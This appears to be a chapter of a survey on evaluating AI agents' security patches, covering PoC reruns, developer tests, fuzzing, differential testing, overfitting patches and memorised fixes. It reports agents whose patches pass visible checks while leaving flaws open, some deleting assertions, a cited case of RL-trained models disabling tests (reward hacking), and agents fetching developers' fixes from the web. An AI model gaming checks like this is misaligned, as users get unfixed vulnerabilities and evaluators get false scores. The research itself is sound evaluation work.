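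Newer models do better, but many of their patches still pass the PoC and fail the developer's test. Le and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PVBench, used developers' tests to check patches for 112 bugs. Of the cases that passed the PoC, 38 of 87 (43.7%) failed the developer's test with Claude Sonnet 4.0, 41 of 95 (43.2%) with Sonnet 4.5, and 33 of 101 (32.7%) with Opus 4.7. Only one of the 734 results from all their experiments failed the PoC but passed the developer's test, so an evaluator who had to choose between the two would lose very little by keeping the developer's test.

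### More inputs: how PatchBench checks a patch

A developer's test usually covers a handful of inputs. The third wrong patch to the weather program passed its test because the test never reached the second caller. PatchBench uses fuzzing to generate many more inputs.

In the first, directed stage, a fuzzer called ConcFuzz follows the original PoC's path through the program up to some branching point, then departs from it. This produces new crashing inputs closely related to the PoC, as well as benign inputs that run through the same part of the code, where a clumsy patch is most likely to break something. In the second, undirected stage, the project's usual fuzzer starts from at most ten inputs and tries to reach as much of the program as it can. Each stage runs for ten minutes on the vulnerable program. The directed stage finds a median of 33 new PoCs per flaw, compared with 4 for the undirected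 stage.

The evaluators then remove duplicates and run every input on both the vulnerable program and the one with the reference patch. Inputs that trigger the original crash only in the vulnerable program go into the crashing set. Inputs that cause no sanitizer error in either program go into the benign set. For the weather program, inputs with stated lengths of 33, 90 and 255 would go into the crashing set, and those with names of 5 or 32 bytes into the benign set.

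The agent's patch has to pass four checks:

1. No input in the crashing set causes a sanitizer error.
2. No input in the benign set causes one either. This catches patches that introduce a new memory error.
3. On each benign input that allows a comparison, the program's final output matches that of the reference-patched program. The output might be decoded values, a parsed object or the contents of a file.
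4. The program passes every unit test that the reference-patched program passes.

The third check needs some preparation. Some programs give a different output each time, so the evaluators run the reference-patched program three times and discard any input whose output varies. For other programs, random inputs are so malformed that they produce only errors. The chemistry library RDKit, for example, expects files that describe molecules in a fixed format, so a script wraps each generated input in the smallest valid file that will hold it.

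Shen and colleagues tested whether comparing outputs was worth the effort. They read the 18 patches by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that failed only this check, and found that all of them were wrong.

They also read patches that had passed all four checks, to look for incorrect ones that the checks had missed. The patches left the cause partly unfixed in 6.8% of cases for Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, and 7.1% for Codex. Given the number of tasks each agent solved, that is about 7 of 103 patches and 9 of 126. These patches had changed the program in ways that none of the generated inputs exercised. The fuzzers run on the vulnerable program, so nothing directs them towards code that the agent has added. The researchers suggest using symbolic execution to find inputs that reach both the agent's edits and the developers'.

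PatchBench can also miss wrong outputs because it compares outputs only on the benign set, which excludes any input that crashed the old program. It would put `range(9.9, '0')` in the crashing set, where a patched program passes whether it returns the right answer or an error message. The generated PHP patch would therefore pass on that input, although it breaks the second of the two conditions. Fuzzing and the developer's test can catch different errors, so an evaluator who has both should use both.

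### Comparing the inside of the program

Meta's AutoPatchBench benchmark first fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes. Unlike PatchBench's method, this exercises the agent's new code. It then runs the agent's version and the version with the reference patch on the same inputs under a debugger and compares their variables, which Meta calls white-box differential testing.

The agent and the developers may have edited different functions, which makes it difficult to decide where to compare the two patched programs. AutoPatchBench records the chain of calls leading to each edited function and finds the lowest function that the chains share. It then compares the arguments, local variables and return values in that function's caller. For example, if the agent edits `copy_name`, the developers edited `read_length`, and the lowest shared function is `load_record`, the comparison takes place in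 `main`, which calls `load_record`.

Several compromises make this comparison workable. If both programs run out of time, the benchmark treats them as equivalent. It runs each input three times and ignores values that vary between runs. It also ignores any field with "build" or "time" in its name because these caused false alarms, although the time of a reading might well matter in a program that loads weather records. For some flaws, the PoC never reached the code that the developers changed, so there was nothing to compare.

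Security experts checked the method on 44 patches written by Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model from 2025. All 44 had passed the ten minutes of fuzzing.

| | Passed the comparison | Failed the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accepted the patch | 5 | 0 |
| Experts rejected the patch | 7 | 32 |

Fuzzing alone did badly here, since the experts rejected 39 of the 44 patches that passed it. The comparison removed 32 of those 39, but 7 of the 12 patches it accepted were wrong, a false discovery rate of 58%. The documentation in Meta's *AutoPatch* nevertheless labels the share of patches that pass both stages as "correct patches", which overstates how many are correct.

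The comparison accepted all five patches that the experts had accepted, but five patches are too few to be strong evidence that it rarely rejects good ones. A method that wrongly rejected 40% of good patches would still accept all five about one time in thirteen.

### Reading the code

Researchers scored several older repair systems by how closely the text of a patch resembled the developers' patch. The simplest measure is whether the two are identical. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the short runs of words or symbols that they share, and CodeBLEU also compares the structure of the code and how values move through it. These measures take little computation and don't need a working build, so researchers still use them for flaws that nobody can reproduce.

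Scores based on how closely a patch's text matches the developers' patch are poor measures of correctness. In the weather program, a patch that rejects names longer than 32 bytes differs by a single digit from one that rejects names longer than 31, so the two would get nearly the same score. A correct patch can also look quite different from the developers'. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which about a quarter of the correct automatically generated patches were written differently from the developers' patches but did the same thing.

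A language model judging a patch can consider what the code means, so it might notice that a second caller is unprotected even if no test reaches it. But it might also accept the same plausible but mistaken reasoning that produced the patch. CWE-bench limits the effect of such mistakes by excluding its judges' verdicts from the final score.

Human review is the most trusted check, and researchers measure the others against it. Reviewers found the 172 circumventions in PVBench and the incomplete repairs in PatchBench. Human review is slow, so most studies review only a sample. Yu and colleagues surveyed earlier studies that relied on expert comparison and found that none disclosed the experts' criteria. This makes the results hard to compare, because two careful reviewers can disagree about a patch that works but is ugly.

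Under PVBench's public criteria, a patch matches the developers' fix if it changes the same function, needs the same order of time and memory, and has equivalent logic with no unintended side effects. Each author classified the patches separately, and they then discussed disagreements until they agreed. The first criterion is stricter than correctness requires. For example, adding the same check to both callers of `read_length` could properly repair the weather program, but this patch would not count as a match.

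### Checks that are too strict

The errors described so far are mostly wrong patches that pass. A check can also fail a patch that is good, or at least secure, and this matters just as much when counting the vulnerabilities an agent leaves open.

Developers write tests to protect their own fix and have no reason to allow for other solutions, so their tests often specify far more than security requires. A test for the image library Exiv2 specifies the exact exit code and text of the program's messages. One for the XML library libxml2 requires a particular sentence about a circular definition. Python's tests may require a `TypeError`. An agent's patch could safely reject the dangerous input and still fail because it words the message differently. Le and colleagues, who recommend developers' tests, acknowledge that some may be too narrow.

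The 42.3% from PVBench is therefore not the share of patches that left a vulnerability open. The researchers sorted the 1,250 failures by cause:

- In 680 (54%), the patch was in the right place but broke the program's specification, as the `range()` patch did.
- In 515 (41%), the patch changed a different function from the one the developers changed. The researchers call this an incorrect root cause.
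- In 55 (4%), the patch was poor code in some other way.

These categories don't show whether an attacker could still exploit the program. The `range()` patch damaged a useful function, so a maintainer should reject it, but it would protect users from the reported crash. Patches in the second group are more worrying, because a check placed far from the cause often leaves other ways to trigger the bug. One Python bug arose when a script deleted a list of fields that every object of a certain kind must have. The developers made Python refuse to create an object without the list. The generated patch instead added a check for a missing value in the general-purpose function where the crash occurred, so Python could still create invalid objects. The developers' test doesn't show whether any of those objects could cause another crash.

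Sometimes a small difference in the code leaves the vulnerability open. In an LLVM bug, the sum of two numbers could be too large for the space reserved for it. The generated patch added the numbers first and then checked whether the result was smaller than expected. The C++ standard doesn't define what happens after such an overflow, so a compiler can assume that it never occurs and delete the check from the finished program. The researchers classified this patch as poor code, the smallest and mildest-sounding of their three groups.

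Comparing internal states can be too strict in another way. Suppose an agent repairs `read_length` in the weather program as the developers did, except that it returns −2 for a name that is too long, where they return −1. `load_record` rejects any negative number, so the two programs behave identically for every user. But AutoPatchBench would compare the variables in `load_record`, find −2 in one program and −1 in the other, and report a difference. Shen and colleagues compare only final outputs because equivalent programs need not pass through the same intermediate states.

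Even a check that compares only final outputs will reject an agent's patch if its behaviour is reasonable but differs from that of the developers' patch. A live project has no reference-patched program to compare against, and comparing with the vulnerable version would penalise changes that a correct fix has to make.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by reporting security checks and behaviour checks separately, as PatchBench does. A patch that fails only the behaviour checks may still have fixed the vulnerability. To show that the vulnerability remains, someone has to find an input that triggers it in the patched program.

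## Patches that pass the tests and leave the flaw

An agent repairing the weather program keeps editing until the program builds, the PoC no longer crashes it, and the old tests pass. Many different edits would meet these conditions. A patch that passes every available check is called plausible. A plausible patch that is wrong is called overfitting, because it satisfies the tests but not the requirement they are meant to check.

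The sanitizer report makes one kind of overfitting patch especially easy to write, because it identifies the line that crashed, and an `if` statement just before that line will usually stop the crash. Finding the mistake that sent a bad value there requires reading more code, and a patch can pass the checks available to the agent without fixing that mistake. PatchBench's instructions are to repair the root cause, but the two test commands they include only compile the program and rerun the PoC.

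To see where these patches change the code, Shen and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench's 300 tasks. It passed 97.3% of them, and 81% of its patches changed a function on the crash stack. That is often the right place, since the developers also changed a crash-stack function in 208 of the tasks. In the other 92, the developers fixed the flaw elsewhere, but 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function on the stack and passed.

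### Overfitting before agents

The term "overfitting" comes from machine learning, where a model overfits if it does well on its training data and badly on new data. Smith, Barr and colleagues applied the idea to two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). GenProg deletes pieces of code or copies them from elsewhere in the program, favours the variants that pass more tests, and recombines them. TrpAutoRepair tries single random edits.

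The researchers used 998 buggy programs by students in an introductory C course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the specification and one designed to cover every branch of a model solution. The repair tools could use one suite to produce patches, and the researchers graded the patches with the other. The patches often broke behaviour that the first suite didn't test, and suites that covered less of the program led to worse patches. When a program already passed most of its tests, TrpAutoRepair often made it worse. The students overfitted to the tests about as much as the tools did.

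In the same year, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems. The overwhelming majority were incorrect, and most failed the tests used to validate them, which errors in the evaluation software had hidden. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that only deletes functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches as the earlier systems, and at least as many that passed the tests. Because deleting functionality was enough to match those systems, passing the tests was weak evidence of repair.

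Agents are far more capable than these tools because they can read the program, form a theory of what causes the flaw and write new code. But they still tend to stop when the checks they can see pass, and their wrong patches are harder to spot because the code looks like a programmer's work.

### A wrong constant in mruby

A flaw in the Ruby interpreter mruby, CVE-2022-1276, shows how a sensible-looking patch can miss the cause. mruby has a compiler, which turns a program into bytecode, and a virtual machine, which runs the bytecode. Both must use the same layout for a function's arguments. The compiler puts up to 14 arguments in separate registers, but packs 15 or more into an array held in a single register. The virtual machine chooses how to read them based on the number of arguments.

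The mistake affected assignments to part of a string, which Ruby handles as a function call. A keyword argument and the assigned value take two more places, so with 13 positional arguments the total is 15 and the compiler must pack them. The compiler function `gen_assignment` set the limit to 13 for this case, but its later test for whether to pack used 14.

The compiler therefore left 15 arguments unpacked. In the virtual machine, a count of 15 means that the arguments are packed in an array, so it treated an ordinary value as the array's address. The sanitizer reported the resulting out-of-bounds read in the virtual machine, although the mistake was in the compiler. `gen_assignment` had finished before the crash, so it was not on the stack.

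The developers corrected the packing condition in the compiler. As Shen and colleagues describe, the agent left the compiler alone and added a check at the crash site that the first argument was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but it failed in two ways:

- **It left other routes open.** Several routines in the virtual machine read arguments, and the agent protected only one. A similar assignment to part of an array still caused an out-of-bounds read.
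- **It let the program compute wrong answers.** If the first argument really is an array, it passes the new check. The virtual machine then unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list, and the function works with the wrong values.

Testing with more crashing inputs could reveal routes to the flaw that the patch leaves open, but not wrong answers on inputs that never crashed the original program. To find those wrong answers, an evaluator would have to compare the patched program's output with that of a correctly fixed program.

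### Eleven agents on PatchBench

SEC-bench is a weak measure of how often an agent finds the cause of a flaw, because an agent that always edits a function on the crash stack will often edit the right one. PatchBench includes only flaws whose fix lies outside the stack, as in mruby. This makes it a better test of diagnosis, but its failure rates don't apply to security patches in general.

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on the 213 tasks. Eight were general coding agents: Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the open-source harness OpenHands with six different models. The other three were the top systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, which the researchers ran with newer models. Each agent had a budget of $5 per task, except Atlantis, which had $20 because it runs four groups of agents at once.

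| Agent | Stopped the original PoC | Stopped all PoCs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
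| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |
| Average | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

On average, the agents stopped the original PoC in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%. Rerunning only the PoC would therefore have inflated the average score by a factor of 1.83. Even Codex, the best agent, stopped the PoC in 97.2% of tasks but solved only 59.2%.

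Ranking agents by the PoC alone can also put them in the wrong order. With both models running in OpenHands, GPT-5 stopped the PoC in about 39 more tasks than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved about four fewer. Four tasks are too few to show that Gemini was better at patching, but GPT-5's large lead in stopping the PoC did not reflect better repairs.

Raising the spending limit to $25 improved Codex only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and Claude Code only from 56.8% to 58.2%. One likely reason the gains were small is that an agent whose patch already passes the PoC has no sign that anything is wrong, so it has little reason to spend more. Sixty-seven tasks went unsolved by all 11 agents.

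The systems from the AI Cyber Challenge did worse than general agents using the same models, partly because their designs compensate for weaknesses of older models. One of Atlantis's agents can change only a single function per patch. RoboDuck ends its run if it can't apply a patch and has no earlier one in place, and Buttercup's search tool failed to find relevant code in 23.5% of tasks. These systems' low scores are therefore due to many runs that produced no patch, as well as to overfitting.

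### Four ways to fail

Shen and colleagues then examined patches that stopped the original PoC but failed a later check. They identified four patterns.

The most common kind was an incomplete guard near the crash. It accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 such patches, 47 of Claude Code's 87, and 39 of the 72 from Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenHands. In the chemistry library RDKit, for instance, Codex's patch enlarged one array just before the point where the program wrote past its end, but other inputs still carried the same bad values into different arrays. The weather program's patch, which protects only `load_record`, has the same weakness.

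In other cases, the agent removed the danger but left or introduced wrong behaviour because it had misunderstood the cause. Assimp, a library that loads 3D models, had a loop that could skip a face of a model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow but changed the number and arrangement of faces the library returned. Such a patch can stop the crash on every crashing input and still fail when an evaluator compares outputs.

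Some agents deleted the operation that crashed or the feature that contained it, much as Kali did. Buttercup stopped an overflow in nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, by removing the whole block that extracted information about encrypted connections. Deletion can be the proper fix in some cases, such as removing the second release when a program releases the same memory twice.

The least common pattern was a check so broad that it rejected valid inputs, as in the weather program's patch, which refuses names of exactly 32 bytes. Shen and colleagues observe that agents more often make their checks too narrow.

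The researchers give no complete counts for the last three patterns, but they classified the 18 Codex patches that failed only the comparison of outputs. Fifteen came from misunderstanding the cause and three from a check that was too broad. Without this comparison, the share of tasks counted as solved would have been an average of 8.1 percentage points higher across all 11 agents.

### Do newer models overfit less?

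Le and colleagues gave 112 old bugs to three generations of Claude models, using the same harness for each.

| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

Success on the developer's test rose by 16.9 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the PoC, although Le and colleagues write that it rose much more slowly than success on the PoC. Their claim fits the change in failures better. PoC failures fell by 56%, from 25 to 11, while failures on the developer's test fell by 30%, from 63 to 44.

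Newer models are therefore stopping more crashes and producing better repairs. But the PoC will soon be useless for measuring further progress, because Opus 4.7 had only 11 PoC failures. Each model ran only once on each bug, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Small patches and narrow patches

Overfitting patches are often only a few lines long, but their small size does not seem to be why they overfit. The correct fix for the PHP `range()` bug changed one line, and the correct fix for mruby changed one condition. Smith and colleagues also found that trimming GenProg's patches to the edits they needed did not reduce overfitting.

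A patch is narrow if it makes the program safe for the reported input, or for some similar ones, but not for every input that triggers the flaw. An agent could add the array check to every mruby routine that reads arguments, but this long patch would still be wrong, because real arrays would pass the check and the program would compute wrong answers. Correcting one condition in the compiler covers all these cases.

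Large patches can also hide mistakes. Shen and colleagues describe the wrong patches that slipped past all of PatchBench's checks as overly invasive.

A check at the crash site is the right repair when the value that reaches it is legitimate and the code there mishandles it. Meta's introduction to AutoPatchBench gives a simple example, in which a function copies a string into an eight-byte block of memory without checking the string's length. Nothing earlier in the program ensures that the string will be short, so the check belongs in this function. Meta's repair limits the copy to seven characters and an end marker, though whether the program should shorten a long string or reject it depends on what the string is for.

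In mruby, the compiler was supposed to provide an array when the virtual machine counted 15 arguments. The compiler broke this rule, so it needed the repair. A maintainer might still want an extra check in the virtual machine to guard against future mistakes, but this would not replace the compiler fix.

### Letting the agent see the test

Agents improve a patch by testing it and trying again, which could also lead them to write patches that only satisfy the test. To measure the effect of showing an agent the PoC, Le and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 on 62 bugs in Go projects, first without the PoC and then with it. These PoCs were short, readable programs that called the vulnerable code.

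Giving the agent the PoC raised the number of patches that stopped the crash from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developer's test rose only from 26 to 30. An evaluator who checked the patches only against the PoC would have greatly overestimated the improvement. For 25 C and C++ bugs, access to the PoC changed neither result. Most of those PoCs were unreadable data files, and the agent already had a crash report that pointed to the fault.

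*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) studied repeated refinement on 449 ordinary bugs and feature requests in Python projects. One system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the description of the issue. If the patch failed the test, a language model could revise either one, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then ran the developers' hidden tests on the patches.

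With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests before refinement, but 50 of them failed the hidden tests. Refinement produced another 22 patches that passed the generated tests, and 14 of these failed the hidden ones. This raised the overfitting rate, the share of patches passing the generated tests that failed the hidden tests, from 21.8% to 25.5% (64 of 251). With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

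In one of the issues, the web framework Django displayed JSON data in Python's format instead of JSON's. The refined patch passed a generated test that contained one ordinary value. The hidden test also contained a value that JSON can't represent, which Django had to display as text. With the patch, Django would display an empty field instead.

Refinement may not have caused the extra overfitting, because the 22 patches came from issues where the first attempt had failed, which were probably harder than average. Overfitting persisted when Claude couldn't see the generated test and was told only whether its patch had passed. Of the 18 patches that then passed, 13 still failed the hidden tests. Refinement did help slightly, resolving five more issues after allowing for patches that were already correct and two that it broke.

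Ahmed and colleagues also showed the models the developers' tests. Only 5.8% of Claude's patches that passed these tests then failed the regression tests. This large apparent improvement is uncertain because the models could now see tests that had previously been hidden. A patch that fitted those tests too closely would have counted as correct unless it also broke an older feature.

### Can software detect overfitting?

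Researchers have built tools that try to recognise overfitting patches without access to the correct fix. Some look for suspicious patterns in the code, some run extra tests, and some use a model trained on labelled patches. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these tools on patches for Java bugs.

LLM4PatchCorrect was the most accurate detector on patches from ten older repair tools. It rejected 87% of the overfitting patches but also 55% of the correct ones. Invalidator, which runs extra tests, kept 92% of the correct patches but accepted 65% of the overfitting ones. On patches from RepairLLaMA, a language model, none of the five detectors did significantly better than chance on a measure that counts both kinds of error.

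Williams and colleagues also report that picking patches at random matched or beat each detector on 71% to 96% of 45 bugs. This comparison is unfair to the detectors because it assumes that a developer using one reads every wrong patch it accepted before reaching a correct one, while a developer picking at random stops once there is a 95% chance of having seen a correct patch. For example, one bug had 8 correct patches and 21 wrong ones. A detector that accepted all 29 would leave the developer picking at random, but the comparison would count 22 patches to read with the detector and 8 with random selection. The detectors' error rates are better evidence that they work poorly.

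High reported accuracy can also mislead. In *ComPass*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) report 88.35% accuracy for a trained detector on 2,274 patches. Their other figures imply that nearly half of those patches were correct, compared with only 16% of the patches that Williams and colleagues took from older tools. If the ComPass detector made errors at the same rates on that second set, about two in five of the patches it accepted would be wrong. Neither study included patches by agents, so it is unknown how well these detectors would work on them.

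### Training on false passes

Developers can train language models on successful repairs or reward a model each time its patch passes the tests. Le and colleagues warn that every wrong patch that passes then trains the model to write more patches like it. A correct patch that fails because of a faulty test makes the model less likely to write good repairs.

Meta suggests using AutoPatchBench's tools as a source of rewards for training models. In Meta's own trial, Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, produced patches that built and stopped the crash for 61.1% of tasks, but only 5.3% also passed fuzzing and the comparison with the reference patch. If the model had been rewarded for stopping the crash, about nine in ten rewarded patches would have failed these stricter checks. Rewarding only patches that passed the stricter checks would probably still have rewarded some bad ones, since Meta's experts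 found incorrect patches among those that passed.

Le and colleagues did not train a model to measure this effect, but there is evidence of a related one. Ahmed and colleagues cite a finding by Baker and others that training frontier models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks could lead them to disable tests instead of improving the code. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

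### Misdiagnosis or gaming?

An agent that puts a guard in the wrong place may have misunderstood the bug, or it may have recognised that the cause was elsewhere and submitted the guard because it would pass the tests. Shen and colleagues describe agents as taking shortcuts and exploiting the structure of benchmarks, but the location of a patch doesn't show which happened, and the mruby patch would look the same in either case.

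Models misdiagnose flaws even when they have no test to exploit. Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, asked a Gemini Flash model to repair 64 Java vulnerabilities in a single step. The model saw the vulnerable code and the category of weakness, but couldn't run anything or see any tests. Of 319 patches, 79 were correct and 42 did not compile. Al-Maamari attributes all the other failures to a wrong repair strategy, including 33 patches that passed the functional tests but left the program exploitable. The Claude models in the three-generation comparison didn't have the PoC either, yet each produced more than 30 patches that stopped the crash but failed the developer's test.

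Code that checks for the exact bytes of the PoC, or a change that disables a test, would be stronger evidence of gaming the tests. Even deleting an assertion, as some patches in PVBench did, is ambiguous, because the agent may have concluded that the assertion was wrong. A record of the agent's work is more useful evidence if it shows that the agent identified the real cause and then chose not to fix it.

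Researchers could separate the two explanations more directly by giving an agent the same bugs in two runs and telling it in only one of the runs that hidden tests will check the cause and the program's normal behaviour. If its patches were much better in that run, the agent had been capable of better repairs and had settled for passing the visible check. If they weren't, it more likely couldn't find the cause.

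## Remembered fixes, leaked answers and evaluation errors

A patch can pass every check, including the developers' own test, because the model memorized the developers' fix during training. Most benchmarks use old flaws whose fixes are public, and companies train models on large amounts of public code. An agent that reproduces a published fix gets a full score, but that score is poor evidence of how well the agent would fix a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Scores are also sometimes misleading because the agent finds the answer in its working environment or because the evaluation software rejects a good patch.

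### Measuring resemblance to the developers' fix

The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether it includes a particular fix. Shen and colleagues instead looked for signs of memorization in the patches. In one SEC-bench task, from the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same boundary check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. But it wrote its own comment, worded the error message differently and changed a loop bound elsewhere, so the two patches would look quite different in a plain text comparison.

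To see past such differences, the researchers built DiffBLEU, which adapts CodeBLEU to code changes. It strips out comments, replaces literal values such as numbers and messages with placeholders, and keeps added lines apart from deleted ones. Then it combines four measures, each between 0 and 1:

DiffBLEU = 0.3*B* + 0.3*K* + 0.2*S* + 0.2*F*

*B* is the overlap between the short runs of symbols in the two sets of changed lines. *K* is the same overlap with extra weight on programming keywords such as `if` and `return`. The other two terms compare the code around the changes. *S* measures how much of its syntax matches, and *F* measures how similarly values move between its variables. Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. Identical changed lines contribute only 0.6, so the surrounding code must also partly match.

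They set the threshold using patches that the model Kimi K2.6 wrote for 100 flaws in ARVO, and checked it on another 100. Three security researchers decided by majority vote whether each patch was substantially similar to the developers' patch. No patch above the threshold was a false alarm, and 1.1% of those below it were similar patches that DiffBLEU had missed. With 100 patches, 1.1% must be a single patch, so at most 13 were above the threshold, and the absence of false alarms is based on very few cases. A more serious limitation is that the researchers judged similarity and could not tell whether Kimi had remembered anything.

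On SEC-bench's 300 tasks, agents exceeded the threshold about twice as often as the same models did on their own:

| Model | Patches above 0.75, model alone | Patches above 0.75, in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |

The models on their own received the code that the developers had changed but couldn't see the rest of the repository or run anything. The agents had the whole repository and could build and test their patches. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps a model reproduce what it has memorised.

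### Similar patches without memory

A simpler explanation for at least some of these matches is that short fixes can look alike even when written independently. In the weather program, the natural repair is a line in `read_length` that returns −1 if the length is above 32. Two programmers working separately would write nearly the same line, and DiffBLEU would give their patches a high score. Many of SEC-bench's reference patches must be about as short, since the first 200 edit 17.3 lines on average, even with one patch of 650 lines included.

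Agents could also exceed the threshold more often because they reach fixes similar to the developers' on their own. An agent that can test its work discards attempts that fail, and working repairs probably resemble the developers' fix more often than broken ones do. But a high DiffBLEU score doesn't prove that a patch works, because DiffBLEU ignores the exact numbers in the code.

It can also miss a remembered fix. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that a model may remember the idea behind a fix and write it in a different form, and that an agent's many rounds of editing can change the patch further.

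An older approach measures how predictable the developers' fix is to the model. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Mamede and colleagues, 2024) found strong signs that an older model, codegen-multi, had memorized Defects4J, a popular set of Java bugs, but only limited signs for Llama 3.1. This method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each piece of text, which many companies don't release. Code can also be predictable just because it is conventional, and *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) cautions that predictability alone isn't definitive proof of a leak.

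A more direct test is to compare flaws from before and after a model's training cutoff, since the model can't have learned a fix that appeared after its training data ended. Lee and colleagues did this on SEC-bench with 15 flaws from before each model's cutoff and 15 from after it. GPT-4o repaired five of the older flaws and six of the newer ones, while Claude 3 Haiku repaired three older and two newer ones. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.27), but with so few flaws, they could have detected only a very large effect. They also dated each flaw by when its CVE identifier was reserved, which can be later than the fix.

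Wu and colleagues have much more data, though on ordinary bugs. To test whether a model has seen a repository, they give it the start of passages that recur there and count how often it supplies a rare word that the context doesn't reveal. Then they check whether the fix was in the repository just before the model's training cutoff. On three open models with known training data, this method separated seen from unseen fixes well. They then applied it to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, and recalculated each model's published score, leaving out tasks whose fixes the model had probably seen.

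GPT-4, from March 2023, solved 22.4% of all the tasks but only 12.9% of the remaining ones, a relative drop of 42.5%. Doubao-Seed, from May 2025, fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, a relative drop of 5.2%. Part of each drop is unrelated to memory, because the remaining tasks are harder on average. If Doubao-Seed had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, its score would still have fallen to 76.3%. The added difficulty therefore accounts for more than half of its drop, but only about a quarter of GPT-4's by the same calculation.

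So memory seems to have inflated the scores of early models considerably and those of later ones much less. Wu and colleagues note that other recent security benchmarks have also found limited effects from memory. Memory also doesn't explain overfitting patches well. As Le and colleagues argue, a model that mostly recited the developers' fixes would usually pass the developers' tests, but many patches that stop the PoC fail those tests.

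### Moving an old flaw into newer code

An evaluator can avoid relying on these tests by making the old fix unusable. Shen and colleagues did this for PatchBench in two steps.

The researchers first transplant the flaw by applying the developers' patch in reverse. They use bisection to find the newest version of the project where the reversed patch applies, the program still builds, the PoC triggers the same sanitizer error, and the developers' patch still stops the crash. If the code around the flaw has changed, the software looks for the right place by matching fewer and fewer neighbouring lines. The researchers drop the task if it never finds a match.

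The original patch might still work at this point, so the second step rewrites the code around the flaw without changing what the program does. One tool renames variables, restructures loops, swaps blocks and operands, and inserts confusing but harmless code. Another makes changes that depend on the context, such as moving a condition into a new function. The researchers manually repaired any rewrite that broke the program.

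On the resulting tasks, the share of patches above the DiffBLEU threshold fell to 0.0% for Codex, 1.4% for Claude Code and 0.9% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. About 40% of the patches scored zero, meaning they changed none of the places that the reference patch changed.

This fall is the study's best evidence that the agents were remembering fixes on SEC-bench. Codex solved 126 PatchBench tasks. If correct repairs naturally took the same form as the reference, some of those 126 should have scored above 0.75, and none did. But PatchBench contains only flaws whose repair lies outside the crash stack, and such flaws may allow more varied repairs than a missing bounds check does. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run the agents on the same flaws before and after the move.

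Rewriting the code stops an agent from pasting in an old patch, but the underlying mistake stays the same. A model that remembers that mruby's compiler used the wrong limit could look for that mistake in the rewritten version. Newly written flaws avoid this problem, at least until someone publishes them. In *CWE-bench*, success rates on the public and private tasks differed by an average of 2.7 percentage points across 11 agents, with six doing better on the public set and five on the private one. If later models do much better on the public tasks, memory will be a likely reason.

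### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent can sometimes look up the developers' fix instead of remembering it. Stricter checks don't catch this, because a copy of the developers' patch passes all of them. Le and colleagues found three ways to get the fix in their own runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The most obvious source of leaked answers is the web. While working on a flaw in a Go package for the xz compression format, the agent read the bug report and then used its first four actions to fetch web pages, the fourth of which was the developers' fix. Its patch passed both the PoC and the developers' test, and its final message cited the page. Search engines index public bug reports within hours, so any benchmark of historical flaws has this problem. The evaluator has to block all of the container's network access except the connection to the model, because an agent that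 can run commands can download files even with the search tool turned off.

An agent can also find the answer in the project's version history. A bug report for bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from web pages, described the flaw as a recurrence of an earlier one. The agent searched the history for the earlier fix, found a commit with the change it needed, and followed it almost line for line. A human developer would sensibly have done the same, so this is a fault in the test, not misconduct by the agent. Evaluators can guard against it by giving the agent a repository whose history has been reduced to a single commit.

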